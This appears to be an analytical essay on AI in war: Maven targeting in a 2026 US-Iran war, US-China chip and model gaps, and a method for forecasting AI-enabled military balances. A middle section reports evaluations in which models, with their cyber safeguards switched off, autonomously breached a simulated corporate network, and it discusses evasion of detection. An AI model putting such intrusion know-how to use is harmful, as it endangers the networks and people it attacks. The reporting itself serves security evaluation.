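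Maven seems to have a larger effect on the number of staff needed. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, a US Army corps using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the earlier cell. An exercise is easier than a war, but even if the reduction in wartime were a tenth as large, it would free many officers for other work.

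Speed also matters more for some targets than for others. LatestLY reported that Caine, on 8 April, counted more than 4,000 "dynamic" targets, meaning ones that appeared during the fighting. A missile launcher may drive away within minutes, so a faster staff could determine whether such a target is hit. Most of the other 9,000 or so targets were presumably fixed sites such as factories and headquarters, which would still have been there the next day.

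### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a US cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare reports that a preliminary Central Command assessment found that the building had once belonged to a military base and that American intelligence maps did not show its conversion to a school. According to Klare, the site then reached an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and blamed "human error in wartime". Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, according to Newsweek.

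These explanations can all be partly true. Someone failed to update a map, software may have passed the mistake on, and an officer approved the strike. Critics worry most about the approval, because people who check a long list of mostly correct suggestions tend to stop looking closely. Investigators could settle much of this by publishing who or what first proposed the site, when anyone last examined a recent image of it, and how long the reviewer spent on it.

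With so many strikes, even rare mistakes matter. If 99.9 percent of 13,000 entries on a target list were correct, 13 would be wrong. Faster software could reduce that number by comparing each entry with new images, or it could leave people less time to notice mistakes.

### The war aims and the results

The attackers had more than one set of aims. On the first day, Trump and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, both called for a change of government, according to *The fantasy of an easy victory in the war on Iran* (Al-Azzawi, 2026). Hegseth denied that this was the purpose. He said on 2 March that the United States would destroy Iran's offensive missiles, missile production and navy, and that Iran would never have nuclear weapons. Caine later listed three military objectives: to destroy Iran's missiles and drones, its navy, and its arms industry, so that it could not rebuild its ability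 to project power beyond its borders.

| Aim | American claims in April 2026 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy missiles, drones and the factories that make them | The strikes had destroyed more than 85 percent of the arms industry and most missiles, launchers and long-range drones | Iran was still firing missiles and drones in December |
| Destroy the navy | The strikes had sunk more than 90 percent of the fleet, including every submarine | Iran still attacked ships and tried to lay mines |
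| Stop Iran from projecting power abroad | US forces had achieved this | Iran struck several neighbouring countries in July and kept the strait largely closed |
| Prevent a nuclear weapon | The 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites | Negotiators left the nuclear programme to later talks, which stalled |
| Change the government (disputed as an aim) | The government was "desperate, dejected, and in denial" | It remained in power |

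The opening strikes killed Khamenei and many other senior officials and commanders. On 8 March Iran's leading clerics chose his son Mojtaba, whom many consider more hard-line, to succeed him. This was close to what the intelligence council had predicted. Iran's armed forces had also prepared for such losses by decentralising command, an approach its planners called a "mosaic defence" and which Shuker and Milburn trace to a doctrine from 2005. Hegseth said in April that Iranian units could hardly talk to one another, but they may not need to if they have orders to fight on alone.

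Iranian launches fell sharply at first. On 25 March the White House said missile and drone attacks were down 90 percent since the start of the war. Part of the drop surely came from destroyed launchers. But Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) argues that Iran had also become more selective, firing less often and aiming at ports and energy plants in the Gulf, where each hit did more economic and political damage. A count of launches can't show how much each cause contributed. The article adds that there is no reliable public estimate of how many missiles Iran has left.

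Shipping recovered only briefly. In December the naval commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that traffic through the strait had fallen from more than 3,600 ships a month before the war to five or six a day (Xinhua, *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness*, 2026). That would be a drop of about 95 percent. The commander had reason to exaggerate, and an American blockade of Iranian ports caused some of the decline, but British maritime authorities also recorded five attacks on tankers in the region between 4 and 6 December.

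Iran could keep the strait closed even after losing most of its weapons. Suppose a country has 1,000 weapons that can hit ships, and one attack every three days keeps most shipowners away. If bombing destroys 90 percent of the weapons, the remaining 100 will last for 300 days. If it destroys 99 percent, the remaining 10 will last for 30 days. The last few hidden launchers therefore matter much more than the first several hundred, and they are the hardest to find.

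### From ceasefire to renewed fighting

Pakistan mediated a two-week ceasefire that ended the main bombing campaign on 8 April. Iran proposed a ten-point basis for peace that included the withdrawal of US troops from the Middle East and an end to all sanctions. Defense One's *Hegseth declares 'decisive military victory' in Iran* (2026) noted that Washington had rejected such terms before. On 13 April the United States began to blockade Iranian ports.

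In mid-June the two governments agreed to extend the ceasefire by 60 days, reopen the strait and start nuclear negotiations. They signed a memorandum on 18 June, and the United States lifted the blockade. The Straits Times' *US-Iran deal takes effect, questions remain* (2026) reported that tankers were moving again. But by 27 June the two countries were exchanging strikes, and in July Iranian authorities counted American attacks on 95 locations within ten days. The two governments had not reached a final agreement when the deadline passed on 17 August.

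In early December, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described the talks as stalled. The United States was again enforcing a blockade, Iran claimed control of the strait, and both countries were still carrying out strikes, but far less intensely than in March. On 4 December an American F-16 went down over the strait, apparently after another American aircraft fired on it by mistake.

Commentary from the summer dated quickly. Shuker and Milburn wrote in July that Iran was "dictating the terms of the peace". By December there was still no peace, and Iran remained under blockade. It had held out and kept a powerful means of pressure, but had not made the United States leave the region or lift all of its sanctions.

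### The case for military success

The American campaign achieved much of what Caine said it was meant to do. It lasted 38 days, within the four to six weeks that the White House says Trump had planned. Thirteen American service members had died by 8 April, a very low number for an attack on a country of about 90 million people. The White House says Iran's air force, which had been making 30 to 100 flights a day, stopped flying. Iran also lost most of its fleet and much of its arms industry, and will need years to rebuild them.

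In *The Iran War at Six Months*, a collection of short assessments from the Council on Foreign Relations (Cook, Hoffman and Ewers, 2026), Ed Husain argues more broadly that the Arab countries of the Gulf are safer than before. Iran's attacks have pushed several of them closer to Washington, and the United Arab Emirates has intercepted more than 90 percent of what Iran fired at it. In his view, a nuclear-armed Iran in control of the strait would have been far worse.

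This comparison depends on what Iran would have done without the war, and it assumes the war ended Iran's nuclear programme. Husain calls Iran "denuclearized", but the June agreement left the programme unresolved. Steven Cook, writing in the same collection, thinks Iran now has more reason than ever to build a weapon. He calls the situation a strategic defeat for Washington unless it can reverse the setbacks.

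Caine's standard is the fairest one for the military campaign because he stated it in terms of what Iran would be able to do. By that standard, the campaign largely succeeded against the navy and air force and did serious damage to the arms industry. It did not stop Iran from projecting power abroad, since Iran could still fire on ships on the day Hegseth declared victory and later struck Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar, Iraq and Jordan. The White House's list of destroyed targets was evidence of effort and damage, but it was little evidence of whether the remaining weapons were enough for Iran's purposes.

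### How much depended on AI

The war shows that a military with excellent AI-assisted targeting can hit thousands of targets and still not achieve all of its government's aims. The AI may still have made a large difference, but one war isn't enough to tell. Without Maven, the same campaign might have taken months and left Iran with many more launchers, and more Americans might have died. But it might also have gone much the same way with a larger staff, since the United States already had far better aircraft and had bombed Iraq on a comparable scale in 2003.

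Some of the failures had little to do with targeting. Officials cited by Shuker and Milburn believed the navy could probably have kept the strait open if the administration had placed ships there from the start. If they are right, the war's most damaging mistake was a planning decision that better targeting could not have corrected. Ground troops on the Iranian coast might also have changed the result, though probably with much heavier losses. If Washington had aimed only to sink Iran's navy, most people would now call the war a success.

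Munitions were another limit, because a side that finds more targets may run short of missiles sooner. Caine had warned about this before the war. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by August the war's cost and length and the stalemate over the strait had eroded Trump's confidence in Hegseth.

Better AI could still have helped with the hidden launchers. In the example of the 1,000 weapons, raising the share destroyed from 90 to 99 percent shortens the closure from ten months to one. Forecasters should therefore allow for a future system doing better than Maven did in 2026. The Pentagon could provide useful evidence by publishing, for each mobile launcher it detected, how long the strike took to arrive and whether the launcher had already fired or moved. Faster software could make a large difference if most of the missed launchers got away while officers were still deciding, but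 it would make very little difference if the sensors never saw most of them.

The intelligence council doubted that bombing would achieve the political aim of changing Iran's government, because no organised opposition was ready to replace it. Killing leaders faster or hitting twice as many headquarters would not have created such an opposition.

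## Would a lead in AI become military superiority?

The United States was far ahead of Iran in AI in 2026 and still did not get everything it wanted from the war. China would be a different opponent, because it builds some of the world's best models. Analysts usually compare the United States and China by their computing power, their models' test scores, or an estimate of how many months one country's models trail the other's. These are all material measures, and they can mislead much as tank counts did.

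### Chips and data centres

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI, the research group where Cottier and Bye work, used satellite pictures of the site's cooling units to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw, then assumed that Huawei had filled the buildings with chips it had sold about four months earlier. That gave a capacity equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, the usual unit for comparing AI chips. The 90 percent interval was 36,000 to 141,000, so Horinger could have between 3 and 12 percent of Colossus 2's capacity.

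This compares one site with another, not China with the United States. By August, Horinger had used only about 11 percent of the units Huawei had sold of its main AI chip. The wider comparison looks even worse for China, since Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. But Nvidia sells to many countries, and Chinese companies don't rely only on Huawei.

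Whether China seems to be catching up depends on what an analyst measures. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to supply them with data, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's shortage of it relative to Nvidia to shrink almost sevenfold between 2026 and 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory will roughly triple, so the gap in total computing power will only about halve. Electricity is another measure. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how building power plants on a vast scale could help China narrow the gap.

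Before the invasion of Ukraine, analysts counted Russian soldiers who could never have reached the front. It is easy to make the same mistake by counting all of a country's chips, because most of them are used for commercial work. Pruet and colleagues suggest two measures that would help. National Inference Compute would be the rate at which a country can run models of a given quality. Compute Mobilization Latency would be the time a government needs to make that capacity available for national purposes after deciding to use it. Nobody publishes either figure for the United States or China.

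A country that starts a war with too few data centres probably cannot build more in time. Workers began clearing land for Huawei's Horinger data centre in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will not reach 141,000 H100-equivalents until early 2028.

### What model scores leave out

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the chip figures suggest. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best model anyone could download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a lag about twice as long in cyber skills. The gap may grow. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed,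 2026) gives a figure of up to nine months and cites export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one, as the causes.

A country with a small fraction of its rival's chips can therefore build a model almost as good. But running a model also takes chips, so a country with 25 times the computing power could run about 25 times as many copies of the same model. The extra copies would matter little for steering a drone, but they could matter a great deal for searching through intelligence or designing weapons, where a government might want to run a million copies.

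Downloadable models also limit any lead over third countries. If the models that are free to download are three months behind those on sale, every government with enough chips is at most about three months behind too. But the laboratories don't release some of their strongest models, so a government with early access to them could have a longer lead.

An overall score can also hide differences in what models do well. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one number, much as the old power indices combined steel production and troop numbers. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first overall with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. It led because of mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering, so a military that wanted to patch its networks might have preferred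 Fable 5.1.

Their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, roughly tied on the index in November 2026. But their scores differed when *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested them on tasks from Epoch's own work, such as planning research. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, and Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead. Neither model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

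*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons why benchmarks and real work differ. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, their designers often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do, and developers sometimes train models for the test. The paper's tasks come from a single research group, so they can't show which model would be better at supplying a military division. They do show that models with equal index scores can differ greatly on a particular job. That difference may not last. In October the two best models had each averaged 65 percent, so if the tasks and grading stayed the same, the top score rose by 17 points in about three weeks.

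### A network with nobody defending it

Cyber tests come closer to combat because the model has to break into a network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. In April, a model had beaten a smaller, weakly defended network for the first time. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never got through it, but both Astra models did in every completed run. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

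Twelve successes in 12 attempts are strong evidence that the model is reliable on this network. If its true success rate were below about 78 percent, it would have less than a one in twenty chance of succeeding all 12 times. The result shows that a model can find its own route through a fairly well-protected network, cheaply and without human help. Progress since April was also fast enough that any limit observed in 2026 could soon disappear.

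The test is much weaker evidence of how the model would do in a war. The testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, which a government could presumably do too, and a setup error had given it a head start. Most importantly, no security team was watching the network. Suppose a break-in takes 20 steps and each has a 90 percent chance of escaping notice. An unwatched attacker can complete all 20, but if defenders throw the attacker out as soon as they notice something, the chance of finishing is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12 percent. Speed would help the attacker, because a team that takes a day to respond to an alarm would be too late to stop a five-hour attack.

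Another test suggests that AI models have improved less at avoiding detection than at breaking in. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 percent at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 52 percent on evasion, up from 51. It also failed against fully hardened targets. Irregular may define "hardened" more strictly than the institute does, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

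### From a better model to a better army

A better AI model doesn't help an army until trained units can use it. An essay from CSET makes this point using Andrew Marshall's idea of a revolution in military affairs. In Marshall's view, technology only makes such a revolution possible. Armies also have to invent new ways of operating, and often new kinds of unit, as Germany did when it separated its tanks from its foot soldiers.

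The essay's other example is the aircraft carrier. Before the Second World War, the American and Japanese navies both had excellent carriers and aircraft, and the essay credits the American victory to better ideas about how to use them. That explanation is too simple, because Japan was the first to combine six carriers in a single striking force, at Pearl Harbor, and American shipyards later built many more carriers than Japan could. Still, the example supports the weaker claim that navies with similar technology can get very different results from it.

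The essay also concluded that neither the United States nor China had changed its military organisation because of AI. That looks dated now that the United States has used Maven in Iran, where software did work that once needed a far larger staff.

The time from having a technology to having trained units that can use it in war is its fielding time. Suppose the leader gets a new AI capability today and its rival gets the same capability some months later. The leader has an advantage in the field only from the day its own units are ready until the day its rival's are:

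usable window = technical lead + rival's fielding time − own fielding time

| Technical lead | Rival's fielding time | Leader's fielding time | Usable window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | None: the rival is ready 6 months earlier |
| 6 months | 24 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 9 months | 12 months | 12 months | 9 months |

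A one-year difference in fielding time matters more here than the whole gap between the best American and Chinese models, and it is much harder to estimate. If each side's fielding time could be anywhere from 12 to 36 months, a six-month technical lead could give the leader a 30-month window or its rival an 18-month one. Epoch can work out the size of a Chinese data centre from its cooling towers, but nobody seems to have measured how long either military takes to field a new AI system.

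The time needed to field AI probably varies widely by use. Maven took about nine years to go from a new project to use in a major war. Once such software is in place, adding a better model could take only weeks, although the Pentagon had no replacement ready when it banned Claude. Cyber operations may need the least time, because a small unit can use a new model without waiting for a factory. A military could therefore use a lead of six or seven months in cyber skills for about that long.

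The formula also rests on some assumptions that favor the leader. The rival may steal the model, which cuts the technical lead to almost nothing. It can train its units on older models while waiting for the new one. The rival also doesn't have to copy a capability that it can counter, as Russia did by jamming Ukraine's Excalibur shells. If the rival finds a counter three months after the leader first uses its new system, a window of six months shrinks to three.

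### The case for a decisive advantage

The strongest counterargument is that AI could widen the technical lead itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that once AI can do AI research, a decade of progress might take a year or less, and that the resulting systems would then speed up weapons research. He compared the outcome to the 1991 Gulf War, in which he estimated that the coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a similar acceleration in a race between an American and a Chinese laboratory. Pruet and colleagues cite both works for the idea that even a small initial lead could bring a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also takes this possibility seriously and expects rival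 states to sabotage any country that came close to such an advantage.

On this argument, the rival never has time to adapt, because the leader fields several new weapons while the rival is still working out how to counter one. The leader might also find something with no quick counter, such as a way to track submarines or break codes.

A little arithmetic shows how a short lead could become a long one. Suppose that AI makes weapons research ten times as fast, and that the leader starts six months before its rival. In those six months the leader makes five years of progress at the old rate and the rival makes half a year's. When the rival's research speeds up too, it is 4.5 years behind by the old measure, and it stays that far behind for as long as both continue at the same speed. In general,

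gap in years of old progress = (speed-up − 1) × lead in years

To reach 25 years, the middle of Aschenbrenner's range for 1991, a six-month lead would need a speed-up of about 50 times.

The weak point is that research is only part of producing a weapon. As with adaptation during a war, AI may speed up design much more than the prototypes, tests and production that follow. If a fraction *f* of the work continues at the old speed and AI makes the rest *s* times as fast, the overall speed-up is 1 ÷ (f + (1 − f) ÷ s).

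| Work that AI can't speed up | Speed-up of the rest | Overall speed-up | Gap from a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times | 10 times | 4.5 years |
| None | 50 times | 50 times | 24.5 years |
| A tenth | 50 times | 8.5 times | 3.7 years |
| Half | 10 times | 1.8 times | 5 months |
| Half | 50 times | 2 times | 6 months |

If half the work stays slow, even infinitely fast thinking can at most double the pace. The dispute about decisive advantage depends heavily on the fraction of work that stays slow, which probably varies a lot. It should be close to zero for code-breaking and software, and high for submarines. AI could reduce it by replacing some tests with simulations or by running factories.

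Experts disagree widely about how much AI will speed up science. Pruet and colleagues cite Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. They also cite the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that AI could slow science down if it lets researchers make good predictions from wrong theories and so keep those theories longer. Pruet and colleagues think the case that AI will substantially advance science is getting stronger, but they found few measurements of the effect.

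### Objections from the nature of war

Jon Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* argues that AI succeeds in business because of conditions that are absent in war. A decision requires data, a prediction, a judgement about what matters, and an action. AI makes prediction easier, which makes good data and clear judgement more important. An online advertiser has millions of past clicks to learn from and a goal that everyone in the company understands. In war, the enemy deliberately changes its behaviour, each campaign differs from the last, and generals and politicians disagree about what they want.

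Lindsay compares war against eight conditions that, according to the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, make a task suitable for machine learning. War meets hardly any of them. The main exception is tolerance for error, since commanders already accept that some bombs will miss. Another condition is that what the system has to learn should not change quickly, which will be harder to meet if AI speeds up war, as people expect.

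Part of Lindsay's argument is out of date. He was writing soon after ChatGPT appeared, and he called artificial general intelligence science fiction and considered long chains of reasoning a poor fit for machine learning. The models that broke into Zero Energy had to reason through many steps, with no planted route to find. A more basic problem is that the case for decisive advantage depends on AI doing research in a laboratory, not commanding an army, and a laboratory is the kind of orderly, well-funded institution where Lindsay expects AI to do well. His argument is strongest against the idea of AI generals, and against the hope that a weapon designed in a laboratory will work the first time it is used on an enemy.

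Weisiger (2025), a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, accepts in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that a very capable AI would bring military benefits, but thinks people will exaggerate them. One of his arguments, from game theory, is that an opponent who acts unpredictably can't be outguessed. If a defender flips a coin to decide which of two roads to mine, even a perfectly intelligent attacker will choose the mined road half the time. He writes that Germany's victory over France in 1940 came from a gamble of this sort, and that an AI might have found the best gamble available but could not have removed the risk.

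This is a good argument against the idea that AI could win by guessing brilliantly, but it is weaker against better sensors, because an attacker that can see the mines doesn't need to guess. Weisiger considers that possibility and replies that each side will attack whatever gives the other an advantage. Sensors and drones would not survive for long between well-armed opponents, so the side ahead in AI would have to keep replacing them, and its advantage would depend on its factories as well as its AI.

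He also thinks that a cyberattack could not leave an enemy defenceless, because AI has no reliable way to reach air-gapped computers, which have no connection to outside networks. The Stuxnet virus, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, did cross an air gap on USB sticks. But an attacker planning to disarm a country would need a reliable method, because nearly all of its attacks would have to work at once.

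In *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*, a Brookings essay, the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon argues from history that a partial advantage in AI won't make victory quick or predictable. Aggressors often attack because they expect an easy victory, and that expectation often rests on a new technology. Germany trusted its railways in 1914 and its tanks in 1941, when it sent soldiers deep into the Soviet Union without winter coats. Believers in air power expected bombing to terrorise populations into surrender. The United States expected helicopters and bombers to beat the Viet Cong.

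Because the list consists almost entirely of failures, it can't show how often a new technology brings a quick victory, which O'Hanlon concedes does sometimes happen. It is better evidence for his other claim, that leaders are prone to believe in such victories. AI could encourage that belief by seeming to offer a way to kill or cut off an enemy's leadership within hours. A government might then overestimate what its AI could do and start a war that turns out to be long.

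### Nuclear weapons

A lead in AI would be worth much less against a country that could still launch nuclear weapons. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the Stanford political scientist James Fearon argues that AI will not change this. To do so, it would have to make possible either a first strike that destroyed every weapon or a perfect defence. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep its systems off networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb, and the attacker can never rehearse a first strike under real conditions.

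Suppose a country has 200 nuclear weapons, and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99 to the 200th power, or about 13 percent. To have a 99 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.995 percent for each weapon.

The best reply is that the attacker can combine methods. If missile defences stopped nine out of ten of the weapons that survived and took off, each of the original 200 would have only one chance in 1,000 of reaching its target. The chance that none did would rise from 13 percent to about 82 percent, which still leaves close to a one in five chance of a nuclear explosion in one of the attacker's cities. Cutting the links between leaders and launch crews would reduce that risk further. But the failures might not be independent, because a single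 undetected submarine could carry many of the weapons.

The attacker would also have to trust figures that it could not check. Lindsay recalls the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned from an advisory panel on Ronald Reagan's missile-defence programme in the 1980s. Parnas argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions, and that the enemy could change its weapons on the day of battle. Programmers often repaired military software in the field, but a nuclear war of 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for repairs. AI is now far better at writing and checking software, but there is still no realistic test.

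Nuclear deterrence is therefore a strong objection to the claim that an AI lead would let one great power disarm another. The objection is much weaker when the target country has no nuclear weapons, or when neither side would risk nuclear war over the issue in dispute. But Weisiger points out that nuclear powers have often struggled against non-nuclear opponents, usually for political reasons that better weapons would not remove.

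### Sabotage and preventive war

A country that feared falling permanently behind might attack before its rival's lead became decisive. Pruet and colleagues argue that this depends on whether AI's benefits arrive gradually or abruptly. If they arrive gradually, the weaker side can live with being behind, so an attack would cost more than it saved. If a small lead suddenly brings decisive advantage, an attack becomes more tempting. In simplified form, an attack looks worthwhile to the weaker side when

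s × p × D > C

where *s* is the chance that the attack works, *p* is the chance that the leader would otherwise gain the advantage and use it, *D* is the damage this would do, and *C* is the cost of attacking, including retaliation. Suppose *s* is one half and *C* is 10. If the expected damage is 100, the weaker side has reason to attack as soon as *p* exceeds 20 percent. If the damage is only 15, no value of *p* is high enough.

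In another chapter of the collection, Karl Mueller of RAND adds that the weaker side will act on its own estimate of *p*, whether or not it is correct. Even if Fearon is right that a disarming strike is a fantasy, a government may strike first if it believes its rival will soon be able to carry one out. Confident predictions of decisive advantage could therefore help cause a war even if they are wrong.

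Sabotage could also prevent a decisive advantage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect great powers to hold each other back by threatening to damage each other's AI projects, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The large data centres that a leader needs are easy targets. Data centre buildings at Horinger have taken about two years on average to go from a shell to full operation, so destroying a few of them could erase much more than a six-month lead, unless the country could move the work elsewhere. But satellites can photograph a data centre's cooling fans moving without showing which model is running inside, so a rival might strike too late or when there was no threat. The leader could also sabotage its rivals' projects, and might lengthen its lead that way.

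Mueller describes three ways to prevent such attacks. A state can harden and hide its facilities, threaten to retaliate, or offer the other side something, such as access to the technology. Threats work badly against sabotage because the victim may not know who did it. In the collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, disagree on whether a faster race would help. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows how far ahead anyone is, so a quick and open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security.

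### Are past wars the right comparison?

Most of the wars in which adaptation reduced an advantage were between armies with broadly similar technology. When the difference was very large, battles could be as one-sided as believers in decisive advantage expect. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 Sudanese and lost fewer than 50 soldiers. Lindsay calls such battles exceptional, because armies have strong reasons to avoid a second one. In 1896, Ethiopia defeated an Italian army at Adwa after buying modern rifles and artillery from Europe.

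The two battles suggest that a large technological gap is decisive if the weaker side can't buy, copy or steal the technology in time, so the speed of the change matters more than its size. A rival that can download a model three months after its release is closer to Ethiopia's position than to Sudan's, at least in software. If research became 50 times as fast and factories kept up, three months would bring as much progress as about 12 years did before, and a rival without such factories would not have time to buy or build what it needed.

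This should be visible in advance. The clearest sign would be countries with the best AI taking new missiles, sensors or drones from idea to mass production several times as fast as before, in several unrelated projects. That would mean the slow part of the work was shrinking and the wars of the past century were a poor guide. Faster scientific publishing or better simulations would be much weaker evidence, because both could happen while production stayed as slow as ever.

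Cyber tests could give an earlier answer. The AI Security Institute could rerun Zero Energy with the newest model attacking and a six-month-old model defending, and let the defender repair the network and learn between rounds. If the attacker succeeded less often with each round, the defender would still be able to adapt, even at machine speed. If the newer model kept winning nearly every round, a six-month lead would be decisive in at least one kind of conflict.

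## How to make and score a forecast of an AI-enabled balance

Even good tests of cyber defence or drone swarms answer only part of a question about a future war, and someone still has to combine the parts. Many of the failed forecasts left a part out, such as the defender's will, or judged it for one side only. Forecasters will notice such gaps more easily if they always work in the same order:

1. Name the conflict, each side's aims, the date and what would count as success.
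2. Estimate the forces each side could bring to this war in working order. Count AI only where trained units can use it.
3. Judge how well each side would use its forces, applying the same kinds of evidence to both.
4. Judge each side's will to fight and what might break it.
5. List the counters each side could try and how soon most of its units would have them.
6. State probabilities.
7. Write down which observations would change them, and by how much.

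### An imaginary blockade

Suppose Norland, a large country with a lead in AI, wants the island of Sund to sign a treaty giving Norland control of Sund's foreign policy. Norland begins a blockade in 2028. A quick victory means that Sund's government signs within 60 days of Norland first seizing a ship. The countries and their numbers are imaginary.

Norland has 300 warships, but only 110 could take part and only 70 could be at sea at once. All its headquarters have AI targeting software, but only 12 of its 40 drone squadrons have trained with it. Sund's 20 warships would not last long, but its 300 anti-ship missiles might, because they are on trucks. Sund has food for six months but fuel for only 50 days, so a 60-day deadline is much harder for it than a 30-day one.

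Norland's crews have practised blockades only against ships that obey orders, while Sund's missile crews practise moving every night. In an earlier crisis, nearly all of Sund's reservists reported for duty, which is better evidence of their will to fight than a poll. Sund could respond with decoy trucks and night convoys, and Norland would then look for ways to counter both.

One route to a quick victory has three conditions. Norland must have usable superiority when the blockade begins, meaning that its lead in AI has reached its units before Sund has caught up. The forecaster gives this a probability of 0.8. Norland must also use that superiority competently, which the forecaster puts at 0.6 if the first condition holds. Finally, Norland must succeed before Sund adapts, which the forecaster puts at 0.5 if the first two hold. This third condition also depends on Sund's will, because a government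 that gives up in the second week has no time to adapt.

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24

Each of the three conditions seems at least as likely as not, but the chance that all three hold is less than one in four. People often overestimate a plan's chance of success when every step seems plausible.

But 0.24 is the probability of only one route to a quick Norland victory. Sund's main ally might abandon it, or Sund's government might panic even though the blockade was going badly for Norland. The forecaster has to add the probabilities of those routes without counting any outcome twice.

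| What happens | Probability | Chance of a quick victory anyway | Adds to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norland lacks usable superiority | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| It has superiority but uses it badly | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.032 |
| It uses it well, but Sund adapts in time | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.036 |
| All three conditions hold | 0.24 | Already a quick victory | 0.240 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.318 |

The full forecast is therefore about 32 percent. A sceptic who stopped at 24 percent would make Norland look weaker than the sceptic's own assumptions imply. Splitting a route into many steps makes this error larger. Ten steps with a probability of 0.8 each multiply to only 11 percent, but there is usually a way around at least one of them.

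### Conditions with a shared cause

The 0.6 and 0.5 in the example already assume that the earlier conditions hold. If three experts each estimated the overall chance of one condition, multiplying their answers would be a mistake, because the conditions often have a common cause. An army whose officers report failures honestly will probably field AI sooner, use it better and notice the enemy's counters faster.

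Suppose there is an even chance that Norland has such an army. If it does, each of three conditions has a 90 percent chance of holding, and if it doesn't, each has a 10 percent chance. Each condition then has an overall chance of 50 percent, and someone who treated them as independent would get 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. The correct answer is almost three times as high:

0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365

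Good evidence about the shared cause is therefore more useful than equally good evidence about one condition. In this example, learning that Norland's officers hide their failures would cut the chance from 36.5 percent to 0.1 percent.

### Changing one guess at a time

The result of 0.24 comes from three guesses, so it is less precise than it looks. The forecaster can see how much it depends on each guess by changing one at a time within a range that reasonable people might defend.

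| Guess | Range | Probability of the main route |
|---|---|---|
| Usable superiority, 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.95 | 0.18 to 0.29 |
| Competent use, 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.12 to 0.32 |
| Success before Sund adapts, 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.10 to 0.38 |

If all three guesses are too high or too low together, the result could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.61, so "about a quarter" is a fairer description than 0.24. The forecaster should still give a single number, because a range this wide can hardly be wrong. The table is more useful for deciding what to study next, which in this case would be Sund's ability to adapt rather than another count of Norland's ships or chips.

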